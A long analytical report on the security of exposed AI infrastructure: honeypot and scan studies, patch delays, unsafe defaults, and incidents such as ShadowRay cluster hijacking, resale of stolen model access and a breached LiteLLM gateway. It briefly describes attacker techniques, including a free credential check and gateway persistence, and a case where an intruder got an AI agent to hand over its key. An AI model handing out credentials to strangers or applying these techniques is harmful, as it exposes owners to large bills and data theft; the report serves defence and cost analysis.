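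Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses in the first 48 hours. Four of them sent identical code, and Sysdig thought one operator was probably behind them. The other two sent stolen data to the same server and may also have shared an operator, so two operators could have carried out all the attacks.

There was no public exploit for the flaw, so the attackers apparently wrote their own from the published description. The experiments with AI agents had already shown that this can take minutes. But Langflow's flaw was unusually easy to exploit, and a security company is more likely to write about a flaw that attracts attackers. Twenty hours therefore shows how fast attackers can be, but it is probably much shorter than the typical time to exploit.

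### Patching takes weeks

According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to fully patch a vulnerability at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Sysdig used a figure of about 20 days. The next table compares these times with the 20 hours before the first attack on Langflow. The last column assumes that there are four equally serious flaws a year and that they never overlap. The number four is invented.

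| Time from publication to patch | Time open after the first attack | Days open per year with four such flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days (Verizon's median) | 42 days | 172 |
| 20 days (Sysdig's figure) | 19 days | 80 |
| 11 days (forced restart under Windows Autopatch) | 10 days | 44 |
| 1 day | 4 hours | 4 |

If Marlow installs Langflow today and a similar flaw becomes public tonight, a typical patch cycle would leave the server vulnerable for 43 days, with attacks starting after the first day. Patching within 20 days would more than halve the exposure, but the patch would still come more than two weeks after attacks began. To be ahead of the first attacker, Marlow would have to patch on the same day or keep the server off the public internet.

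The median of 43 days may understate how long repairs take. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, and the median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully repaired. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, supplied data on repairs, so many of the machines in the study were probably scanned regularly, unlike a forgotten pilot. If Marlow's contractor learns about the Langflow server 60 days after the flaw becomes public and then takes 43 days to repair it, the server is open for 103 days.

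Regular patching does not fix a missing password. A server without one stays open until somebody notices the problem, and more than half of those that Karl and colleagues tracked stayed open for longer than four weeks.

Sysdig presents its 20 hours as part of a long decline. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 vulnerabilities, as showing that the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. Lbath and colleagues, by contrast, found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to exploitation. If the project groups flaws by year of publication, part of the decline may be an artefact, because recent flaws have had less time to show long delays. In March 2026, for example, a flaw published in mid-2024 was not yet 771 days old, so nobody could have recorded so long a delay for it. This alone could hardly explain a fall from two years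 to a few hours, but it makes the size of the fall doubtful.

### The honeymoon effect

There is also evidence that new software is safer at first. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, such as Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. It measured the time from each release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with a demonstrated exploit, and from that one to the second. In 62% of releases, the first took longer to appear than the second, although one would expect the easiest flaws to turn up soon after release and later ones to take longer. The median release went 110 days before its first such vulnerability was reported, a period Clark and colleagues called a honeymoon.

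Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon to the time people need to learn how a program works before they can find its flaws. The best evidence comes from old code, much of which programmers reuse in the next version. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected an earlier version. When the first flaw was in new code, the honeymoon was almost twice as long as the wait for the second flaw. Some releases had no honeymoon because they shipped with a flaw that was already public. Taking these releases into account lowered the median honeymoon to 83 days.

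If AI infrastructure follows the same pattern, Marlow might have several quiet months if it installs a new release. The honeymoon starts when the developers release a version, so the median honeymoon of 110 days is already over for a release that is four months old. The 110 days also end when someone publicly reports a flaw, and an attacker who finds one earlier has good reason to keep it secret.

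AI products also contain a lot of software that attackers already know. Wiz described an attack on LiteLLM that combined a flaw in its own code with one in Starlette, a general-purpose toolkit for building web services. Someone who had studied Starlette for other reasons would have had a head start. Many AI products also accept requests in the same format, so a script written to test one will often work on another.

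A misconfiguration seems to have no honeymoon, because there is no flaw to discover. Clark and colleagues excluded configuration errors from their analysis of old code, so their results don't test this. The 2021 decoys suggest that attackers' familiarity with a product matters here too. Nomad, a program for managing clusters, and Docker were both open by default, and the scan found 729 open copies of Nomad and 657 of Docker. Yet attackers broke into the Docker decoy 132 times and never into the Nomad decoy, perhaps because nobody had added Nomad to the common attack tools. A little-known AI product might escape attack in the same way until somebody adds it to those tools, but Ollama, with visitors arriving every couple of hours, no longer can.

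### Whether attackers prefer new servers

A short time to first attack means that a new owner has little time to prepare, not that attackers are more active at the start. Karl and colleagues' decoys were equally open throughout the four weeks, so any change came from the attackers. Attacks did not generally peak early. Those on Hadoop continued throughout, while those on Jupyter Lab were rare at first and became much more frequent near the end.

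If attackers keep lists of open servers, as GreyNoise believes, a server could receive more attention the longer it stays open. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, addresses that returned to a decoy kept returning for six to eight days on average, and a few did so for almost the whole 84 days. The period after installation would therefore probably be the worst only if owners left new servers open more often than old ones. Researchers cannot test this with decoys, because they decide how open the decoys are.

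Decoys also differ from Marlow's servers in ways that skew the results in both directions. Most have no firewall or login page, so attackers reach them sooner than they would a protected server. But a decoy has no customers, orders or reputation, so an intruder who specifically wanted Marlow's data would have no reason to visit one. Experienced attackers may also recognise an imitation and leave before they reveal anything.

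The totals are hard to compare as well. GreyNoise counted sessions, Elzer and colleagues counted interactions, and Karl and colleagues counted only successful commands. Totals of 290,887 in one study and 2,195 in another therefore don't show that attacks became 130 times as common. Harmless scans by researchers inflate the first two counts much more than the third. GreyNoise, Sysdig, Zenity and Wiz all sell security products, but the two university-led studies also found that attackers are quick and persistent.

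No study here follows a real company's servers from installation until routine security controls cover them. Such a study would need to record when each server was open to attack as well as when outsiders attacked it, since successful attacks could fall because security improved or because attackers lost interest.

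## Internet scans and the extent of misconfiguration

Unlike decoys, internet scans can partly show how often real owners leave an AI service open to strangers. Published totals of exposed services range from about 10,600 to about a million, mostly because each total covers something different.

### How a scan finds an AI service

Every server on the public internet has an address, and a port number tells the server which of its programs a message is for. Ollama normally uses port 11434, so a scanner can send a short request to that port at every address and look for the reply "Ollama is running". This misses servers set to use another port. Censys, a company that sells data from its own scans, tries all 65,535 ports. Its *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were not on port 11434. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed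 paper, describes the company's map of the internet to help other researchers use the data soundly.

Many researchers search an existing scan of the internet instead of running their own. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They looked for 15 products by port, page title and the header that a web server sends with each page, and checked some of the matches by hand.

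Researchers can also start from domain names. Browsers trust a website only if it has a certificate, and public logs record these certificates. For *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr searched the logs for names beginning with "ai." or "llm." and for the names of popular AI products. He works for Intruder, which sells a service that looks for exposed systems.

Attackers can use the same records. Hou and colleagues mention a public website that lists open Ollama servers, so an attacker may not have to pay for a scan. Marlow's contractor can look up the company's own addresses just as cheaply, which might save part of the $20,000 we invented as the cost of searching for forgotten pilots. But Marlow's addresses would not include a machine that a developer rented for a pilot through a personal account.

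### From reachable to harmful

A stranger can use a reachable service only if it accepts requests without a password. This hurts the owner only if the service has something worth taking, such as computing power, documents or keys. Each condition removes many servers from the count.

On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, or machines counted by address. Over half were in one of Amazon's networks, where more than 70% of the hosts offered at least 49 services. Hosts with that many services are probably decoys. No host at Hetzner, the next largest network outside Amazon, offered more than 26. Censys therefore removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. It then asked two harmless questions of every model listed on the remaining hosts. About 1,500 hosts, or 14%, answered at least one.

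The 14% probably underestimates the share of servers without a password, because an open server can also fail to answer if its model is slow to load. Other researchers found larger shares. Marr sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. Hou and colleagues tested 384, and 57% responded successfully to a request for text.

Decoys could explain much of this gap, since neither Marr nor Hou and colleagues describe removing them, and a good decoy responds to queries. If all 10,500 hosts that Censys removed had responded, its share would have been 57%, the same as Hou and colleagues found. The match is probably a coincidence, but the calculation shows how far decoys alone can shift the figure.

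Of the Ollama servers sampled in the same study, 75% listed their models, 28% responded at the address for deleting a model, and only 2% gave their version number. This is puzzling because Ollama requires no password for any of these requests, so a server should respond to all of them or none unless its owner has put a filter in front of it. Hou and colleagues interpret the pattern as partial protection. They also write that they sent only read-only requests, so a response from the deletion address cannot mean that they deleted anything. The 28% is therefore a weak basis for estimating how many owners could lose their models.

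It is even harder to measure from outside what an open server is connected to. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, used Censys to scan for Ollama servers over 293 days. Its *Silent Brothers* reports that over 48% of the hosts advertised "tool-calling", and treats this as a sign that they can run code or reach other systems. But the label means only that the model can write a tool request in a form that another program can carry out. It doesn't show that the owner has connected any tools.

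Marr found more direct signs of possible harm. On the Ollama servers, 518 models passed requests on to well-known commercial models, presumably at the owner's expense. An open copy of Flowise, a workflow builder, listed the credentials it held. Flowise hid their values, but Marr thought a visitor might still have used the connected tools to extract data.

### Why the totals cannot be added or ranked

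Censys published a wider count in October 2026, covering 44 AI-related products. It found these products at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

| Source | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Services belonging to 15 products | April 2025 | 320,102 |
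| Censys | Ollama hosts | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 293 days | 175,108 |
| Marr | All services on hosts with AI-related names | Published in 2026 | About 1 million |
| Pogorelec, reporting Censys data | Addresses with any of 44 products | July 2026 | 267,915 |

The same Ollama server could appear in every row, so anyone who added the totals might count it five times.

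Marr's total of one million services is the largest and the least specific, because it includes any service on a host with a suitable name, whether or not it runs AI software. The four products for which he gives totals (Ollama, Open WebUI, Flowise and Langflow) come to about 20,000 services, or 2% of the million.

SentinelLABS counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days, but they were never all online at once. Its scanners recorded 7.23 million observations in that time, or about 25,000 a day. If they recorded each host roughly once a day, about 25,000 hosts were online on an average day, which is close to the 21,100 that Censys found on one day. The two counts may therefore cover much the same population, even though the SentinelLABS total is about eight times the Censys total.

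It is harder to explain why Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025 when Censys found only 21,100 hosts five months later. Hou and colleagues searched mainly on Ollama's usual port, which should have lowered their count. The FOFA index they used may have included servers that had already gone offline. They also counted services rather than hosts, and one machine can run many services. They found 6,206 services under one domain name at just two addresses, and thought these were copies that a hosting company had made from one template. Under Censys's rule, machines with so many services would look like decoys.

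Even one company's totals can change when nothing on the internet has changed. In an early preview, Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses for 43 products in October 2025 and over 294,000 nine months later. The final report covered one more product, yet both totals were about a tenth lower. Censys also lowered its count of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities, after concluding that some were probably not real devices. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* had reported about 138,000 of these systems, and the revised count was 134,000.

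The growth rate for AI products changed only from 61% to 63% between the two versions. An error that affects both dates equally distorts a total much more than growth, so a single scanner's growth rate is more reliable than its total.

### Which products lack a password

The share of services that answer without a login varies widely between products. Hou and colleagues tested a random sample of each product. Marr's figures come from servers with AI-related names and certificates, whose owners had at least set up a name.

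| Product | Answered without a login, Hou and colleagues | Open without a login, Marr |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 80% | 31% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 14% | No figure |
| ComfyUI (image workflow builder) | 11% | No figure |
| Langflow | No figure | About 8% |
| Flowise | No figure | 3.5% |
| vLLM | 2.8% | No figure |
| Open WebUI (chat page) | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Hou and colleagues found the share of each product's services that answer without a login. If those shares hold for all the services they could test this way, about 133,000 of 312,000 (43%) would answer without a login. Ollama accounts for 94% of those 133,000, and the share among the other products is only about 5%. The claim that exposed AI infrastructure commonly lacks passwords is therefore mostly about Ollama, the product most affected by uncertainty about decoys.

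Some of the low figures may be unreliable too. vLLM's API key is optional, so one would expect more than 2.8% of its servers to answer requests without one. Their owners may have put a login in front of them, or a search by page title may have picked up pages that only mention vLLM.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, a privacy company, found 36,769 exposed AI services. Only 2% had an HTTP login, which users must complete before the web server shows them anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because many applications have their own login page.

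Missing encryption is a separate problem. Hou and colleagues found that 129,811 services, over 40%, accepted plain HTTP connections. Anyone between a user and such a server can read the traffic, including passwords. A stranger elsewhere on the internet usually can't intercept that traffic, so this figure is a poor guide to how many servers a mass attacker could enter.

Outside Ollama, old software may be a more common weakness than a missing password. Many servers reveal which version they run. Of those running n8n, a workflow builder, Pogorelec reports that 76.1% had a release with at least one critical vulnerability. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, puts the number at roughly 77,000 servers, but says the findings don't establish whether an attacker could exploit them. Exploiting a flaw may require a login, or the flaw may affect a function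 that the owner has turned off.

Such shares can also change suddenly. Marr sampled copies of one AI tool and found serious known vulnerabilities in over 90% of them. When he checked again a week later, somebody had just found a new flaw, and none of the copies had the patch.

Marr concluded that AI infrastructure was more exposed and misconfigured than any other software Intruder had investigated. The company repeated this claim in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. Neither version includes the corresponding figures for other software, so readers cannot check the comparison from either one.

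### Are new deployments more exposed?

Many exposed AI services must be recent. Censys's count of addresses rose by 103,827 in the nine months from October to July, so at least 39% of the July addresses were not in the October count. The true share is higher if new addresses also replaced some of the October ones.

One product may account for about half of the increase. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Six days later, Censys could reach two panels. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted more than 21,000 by the end of the month, and Pogorelec gives 85,478 for 7 April. By the time of the annual report, the number had fallen to just over 54,000. These counts cover all panels that outsiders could reach, including any that required a password.

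OpenClaw shows how quickly exposure can follow a launch, but a rise in the number of exposed copies does not alone show that new deployments are less secure. If the number of companies using n8n doubled while the number of exposed copies rose by 63%, the chance that any one copy was exposed would have fallen. Scans cannot measure this chance because they do not count private installations.

The comparison with industrial control systems doesn't help much either. Their number rose by about 4% over two and a half years rather than nine months, and factories install new control systems less readily than developers try new software. A web product in its own first years of popularity would be a fairer comparison.

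Marr noticed many servers that appeared to be in a "freshly installed setup" without a login. He was describing the state of the software, and a server installed last year and never configured looks the same as one installed this morning. His observation is therefore not direct evidence for the claim about early exposure.

The long scan by SentinelLABS is more useful because it tracked hosts over time. About 36% of its hosts appeared only once. Another 13%, or nearly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations. Most exposures were therefore fairly brief, but about three in four of the hosts found on a typical day belonged to the persistent group.

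Suppose a company opens ten pilots to the internet. Nine stay open for two days each, and the last for 300 days. The last pilot accounts for 94% of the days on which an attacker could have found an open server, so a mass attacker who scans on a random day is much more likely to find that one. The brief exposures still carry some risk, because the median time to a first AI exploit in the decoy network of Amazon's cloud business was 107 minutes in 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026).

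Most of the exposure that attackers meet comes after the first few days of deployment. But if the start of deployment lasts until someone takes responsibility for the system, many of the persistent hosts may still be in it. Researchers can't tell from a scan whether they are, because it doesn't show whether a server has an owner who knows about it.

Two errors affect the estimate of persistence, in opposite directions. SentinelLABS does not describe removing decoys, and a decoy is likely to stay online for months, so some of the 23,000 are probably not real deployments. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so a home server that gets a new address every month would appear as about ten short-lived hosts, even though it was open for all 293 days.

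The counts also include home computers, which makes them a poor measure of how exposed companies are. In one classification by SentinelLABS, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. In another, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% of hosts had no classification.

Neither figure gives the share of hobbyists, because a small company like Marlow may use an ordinary broadband line and a student can rent a cloud server for a few dollars a month. Some exposed systems clearly belong to organisations, since Marr found open copies of Flowise in government, marketing and finance. But counting all 175,108 hosts as company servers would overstate the problem by a large but unknown amount.

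### Changing the default

Each owner of an open server has to discover the problem before fixing it. If all 10,600 of the likely genuine Ollama servers that Censys found needed Marlow's $500 repair, their owners would spend $5.3 million in total. Ollama's developers could instead make the program create a password whenever an owner opens it to other machines. If this cost them $100,000, including help for users whose applications stopped connecting, it would be about a fiftieth of what the owners would spend, and it would also protect people who never read a security guide. But the developers would bear the cost while others got most of the benefit, which may be why such changes come late.

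Defaults seem to matter a great deal. Both scans found a large share of Ollama installations open but well under 1% of Open WebUI installations, even though people often install the two together. Open WebUI has a login by default, while Ollama has no password. The products also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the default alone.

Ollama accepts only local connections by default. SentinelLABS confirms that somebody has to change a setting, as Marlow's developer did, before it is publicly accessible, although Hou and colleagues describe it as public by default. The local-only default probably prevents many exposures, which therefore never appear in scans, but it no longer helps once a colleague needs access.

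Langflow is an exception. Automatic login was still the default when Marr scanned for it, but he found only 25 open copies among more than 300. Most Langflow owners had apparently overridden the unsafe default, perhaps because doing so took only two lines in a settings file. An Ollama owner has to install and maintain another program to get the same protection. The amount of work needed to secure a server may therefore matter as much as its default setting.

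Older products have made similar changes. MongoDB, a widely used database, made local-only connections its general default with version 3.6 in 2017. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access by default on new folders in S3, its storage service. A researcher might treat both changes as natural experiments and compare exposure before and after, but simple counts of open databases or folders would be misleading, as an invented example shows.

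| Invented product | Installations | Share open | Open servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new default | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Added under the new default | 30,000 | 4% | 1,200 |
| Total afterwards | 40,000 | 13% | 5,200 |

The new default cut the risk for each new owner by 90%, yet the number of open servers rose by 30% because the product became more popular and old servers kept their settings. To measure the default's effect, a researcher would have to compare copies installed shortly before the change with copies installed shortly after it. This is harder for MongoDB because extortionists wiped thousands of open databases early in 2017, which gave owners a strong reason to close theirs before version 3.6 appeared.

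Old installations stay open because new defaults don't automatically apply to them. Amazon applied its change only to new folders. Owners of downloaded software have to upgrade to get the new default, and even then an old settings file may override it, as it can in Langflow.

Pogorelec reports that between 5% and 9% of exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, moved to a newer version each month. If upgrades happened at random, half of the servers would have upgraded after about seven to 14 months. For Cleo MFT, a file transfer product, the usual rate was 1.9% a month, so half would have upgraded after three years.

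Owners of Cleo servers updated much faster after the US government listed two Cleo flaws as actively exploited and a ransomware gang claimed attacks. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers that Censys found again were running a newer version. An unsafe default rarely gets that kind of publicity. In all four business products that Censys followed from January 2024 to May 2026, including Jenkins and Cleo, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. The owners of those servers have probably abandoned them, so a better default in the next release will not secure them.

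## Incident reports on hijacked clusters, stolen model access and a breached gateway

Incident reports describe what intruders did once they were inside, while internet scans count the servers that strangers could enter. Three groups of reports, on Ray clusters, stolen access to commercial models and a LiteLLM gateway, are detailed enough to compare on four points: what the owner left open, what the attacker had to spend, what the victim lost, and what the control that would have stopped the attack costs. Some of the figures come from bills or logs, others are estimates based on prices and assumptions, and several of the most important are unknown.

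### Ray clusters

Ray is free software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. A user sends Ray a job, which can be any command or program, and Ray runs it on as many machines as needed. Marlow is too small to need Ray, but Ray clusters are among the most expensive systems that AI companies run.

In March 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, reported that attackers had been hijacking Ray clusters since late 2023 in a campaign it named ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo noticed this campaign in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

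In both campaigns, the owners had put Ray's job interface, which required no password, on a public address. The 2025 attackers identified open clusters by sending jobs that made machines contact an address the attackers controlled. They then used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine in the cluster, so they could spread through it without further break-ins.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers on the public internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They acknowledge some are decoys. They also describe the growth as tenfold, which would give only tens of thousands, so the total is a weak estimate.

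Nobody knows what the attackers spent. They used a free mining program, a free service to record which clusters had responded, and free GitLab and GitHub accounts to distribute their scripts. They copied the method of entry from published examples, and comments in the scripts suggest that a language model wrote much of the rest. They used hijacked clusters to search for the next victims. They still had to keep revising the scripts and move whenever a host closed their account. After GitHub closed one on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

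The victims' losses are unknown too, although the post contains some large sums. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent at list price, or about $8,200 a day. (The post also gives $4 million.) About 60% of the cluster was working at full capacity, so if all of that work was the attackers', they were using machine time worth about $4,900 a day. The owner could have lost much less if it rented a fixed number of machines, because its bill would be the same whoever used them and the main loss would be slower work. If the cluster added machines automatically when it was busy, the theft would have increased the bill.

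Stolen data may have cost more than stolen computing. One hijacked server gave access to a compressed 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. On other machines, the intruders took the login for a production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz put no price on these losses or on the attackers' earnings, but they report that the attackers rose to first place among more than 100 miners in one mining pool.

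A firewall rule would have stopped the attack, combined with a proxy that requires a login if people outside the network need to reach Ray. Ray's makers offer a free tool that checks for open ports, so the main expense is labour, and nobody has measured how much is needed. One day's rent on the $3 million cluster would pay for about 137 hours of work at $60 an hour, far more than a firewall rule should take, even on a complicated network.

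### A flaw or a user's error

The missing password is listed in the public vulnerability records as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's makers dispute that it is a vulnerability. This account of their position comes from Lumelsky and Elbaz, who are not neutral. The makers meant Ray for a "strictly-controlled network environment" and hold that owners must provide security outside the cluster. They argue that Ray is designed to run whatever its users send, and that on a closed network everyone who can send a job is supposed to be a trusted user. In their view, a stranger who can send one has exploited a mistake in the owner's network.

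Ray's makers have a good case that the open interface is a misconfiguration. Lumelsky and Elbaz partly concede this, writing that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", but they object that owners predictably ignore the warning. Attackers were still getting into clusters nearly two years after the first report, including clusters running up-to-date versions of Ray.

The label matters because, with no fixed version to install, a company that applies every patch promptly can stay open to attack. Oligo also warns that tools that look for faulty code or settings will miss these attacks, because running other people's code is normal behaviour for Ray. That may well be true, but Oligo has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells an alternative to those tools.

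A built-in password would keep out strangers who send the same job to every address on the internet, as the attackers in both campaigns did. It would not make Ray safe for every purpose, because anyone who had the password could still run anything. As with Ollama's missing password, the dispute is therefore largely about whether the makers or each owner should do the work of adding a login. Either way, users would have some extra work distributing the password to all their machines and programs.

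By November 2025, Ray's developers had patched some related problems, published advice on safe deployment and released the port checker, but they had not removed the disputed behaviour. The advice and the checker help owners who already suspect a problem, and the owners of hijacked clusters evidently did not suspect one.

### Stolen model access before 2026

A thief who steals a key to a commercial model can use the best systems on the market, whereas taking over a Ray cluster provides only machines. The provider bills the key's owner for the stolen use. The best-known figure for the cost of such a theft is still the $46,000 a day that Sysdig published in May 2024.

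In one incident, intruders stole cloud credentials from a machine running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. That version had a flaw known since 2021. To check whether the credentials gave access to a model, the intruders requested an answer with a maximum length of −1. The error message confirmed that they had access, and because the model never ran, the test cost nothing. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services.

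The $46,000, however, is arithmetic. A token is a fragment of a word, and providers charge by the thousand. Sysdig took the average of the input and output prices for Claude 2, $0.016 per thousand tokens, and the limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, and assumed that a thief would reach that limit in four regions all day:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that Sysdig raised its estimate later in 2024 to over $100,000 a day for a more expensive model, Claude 3 Opus. It also reports that thieves had begun to switch on models the account's owner had never enabled, so a company could face a large AI bill without having deployed any AI.

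### The resale market

A thief can use only so many stolen tokens, so large thefts require customers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) described how one group found customers. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They ran decoys for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, imitating open model servers and connectors.

Scanners compiled lists of open servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines linked to a website called silver.inc tested those servers. They tried placeholder keys like those developers leave in test code, listed the available models and checked the quality of the answers. The website sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

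The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, but this operation accounted for only some of them. Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to several attackers, and by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP connectors. They report an average of 972 sessions a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days average 875. The study contains no bills because the victims were decoys, and the website's income is unknown.

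At those discounts, $1,000 of stolen use would bring in $400 to $600. Other sellers earned much less per dollar stolen. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) covers a November 2026 report on one of them, Jet Night, by Google's threat researchers and its incident response company, Mandiant. Jet Night offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. A thief who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left one company with nearly $1 million in charges, or almost $2 a request. Jet Night would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so the victim probably lost far more than the thieves gained.

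Victims can also interrupt the business by cancelling keys. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Google's researchers thought cancelled keys were the likely cause. Florêncio and Herley's formula accounts for this with the term s, the chance that somebody stops the thief from collecting. The cancellations evidently did not make the trade unprofitable. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026), Google found that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, and a Google adviser said that criminals pay well for company accounts but little for private ones. The $50 per gateway in the earlier invented campaign may therefore be too low for a gateway that holds a large company's keys.

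### Bills that victims ran up

Mandiant handled several thefts of model access in 2026. According to Help Net Security, charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a day, and the largest totals reached about $1 million before the thieves lost access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that costs reached six figures in six minutes, but in the passage it quotes from Google, one group passed $100,000 "quickly", with no time given.

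A software company with three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*. In February 2026 somebody used its Gemini API key to run up $82,314 in charges in two days, according to a developer's post on Reddit. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the bill would bankrupt the company if Google insisted on payment. Whether the company had to pay is unknown.

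Another developer lost about $6,000 through a prototype that had been idle since November 2025. The program that built the web page had copied the API key into the page's code, where any visitor could read it (*~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*). All the charges came on one day in April, and Google's automatic checks suspended the project soon afterwards. *Security post-mortem & suggestion* describes a loss of about $6,700 by a physician building a medical app. An AI coding agent had made the same mistake, although the physician had told it to flag unsafe practices.

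The most informative account comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. A METR researcher had put an app on a rented machine, behind a Google login. The app, largely written by an AI model, had a fault that silently turned the login off and left the app open for several days. According to METR (2026), an intruder asked an AI agent on the machine for its key, then used the key for three weeks. The intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

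METR's staff did not notice because the organisation often runs very large tests. They were also used to odd error messages, and they received no alarming invoice because METR had free credits, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR also had no way at the time to set a spending limit on a key.

| Case | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
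| Sysdig's first calculation, 2024 | $46,080 | One day | Estimated worst case |
| Sysdig's later figure, 2024 | Over $100,000 | One day | Estimated |
| Company whose keys supplied Jet Night | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours | Measured by investigators; payment unknown |
| Software company in Mexico | $82,314 | Two days | Measured, on the victim's word; payment unknown |
| METR | About $600,000 | Three weeks | Estimated value of free credits |
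| Idle prototype | About $6,000 | One day | Measured, on the victim's word |
| Medical app | About $6,700 | Unknown | Measured, on the victim's word |

The thief who supplied Jet Night ran up charges of about $2,000 a minute, compared with $32 a minute in the worst case of 2024. This was possible only because the company's account allowed charges to build up that fast. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports that in a May 2026 case investigated by CrowdStrike, another security company, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed the traffic.

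A spending limit is probably the cheapest control for this kind of theft. It caps the loss, though it doesn't keep the thief out. If the company in Mexico had been able to set a limit of $1,800 a month, ten times its normal use, its bill would have been about 98% smaller. Setting a limit should take minutes if the provider offers one that cuts off use. If the provider only sends an email alert, charges continue until somebody reads it.

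Spending limits suit organisations with steady use. METR's legitimate tests could consume so much that a limit high enough to allow them might also have let much of the theft through. After the incident, METR set up monitoring for unusual use of keys, separated its public apps from its internal systems and hired a security lead. Those measures cost far more than a spending limit, though METR has not published what it spent.

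### One gateway, many keys

A thief who breaks into a gateway can take the keys for every provider at once, instead of collecting them one at a time from careless developers. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) describes a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that its owner had left reachable from the internet, probably with two known flaws. One was in the page for testing connectors and the other in Starlette, and together they could let an outsider run commands. Microsoft was highly confident that the intruders came in through the gateway, but did not prove that they used these flaws.

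The keys they found there differ in value. A provider key works from any computer, so a thief can resell it without touching the gateway again. A virtual key works only through the gateway and within the limits its owner has set. The intruders also used the database login to get from the gateway's machine to records on a separate cloud service, which they had not broken into.

Once they had the keys, the intruders installed a program to use the machine's processor, giving it a name that looked like part of the operating system. They searched for miners that other criminals had left behind and deleted the scheduled tasks that restarted them. To keep their access, they added their own credential for remote login and locked some of their files against deletion. If one tool failed to send the stolen data out, their script tried another.

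Deleting the miner therefore repairs very little. The owner also has to replace every key the gateway held, because the old ones work until somebody cancels them. Suppose Marlow's gateway has four provider keys, which take half an hour each to replace, and 40 virtual keys, which take ten minutes each. At $60 an hour, replacing them all costs $520, not including the work of rebuilding the machine or looking for other damage.

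Microsoft doesn't report the victim's loss, how many keys were stolen or whether anyone used them. The intruders' spending is also unknown, and the priced experiments don't help estimate it because they involved other flaws. Microsoft noted that some of the intruders' scripts had the tidy structure and explanatory comments typical of AI-written code, but drew no conclusion about who or what wrote them. If the intruders did use AI, it might have saved them labour.

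The recommended controls have no prices either. Installing the patches would have closed the suspected route, and might have cost about $180 each time if Marlow's contractor did the work. Those patches would not have stopped every intruder, since Mandiant investigated a break-in through a different LiteLLM flaw. Keeping the management pages off the internet would have helped against a wider range of flaws, and usually requires only a firewall rule.

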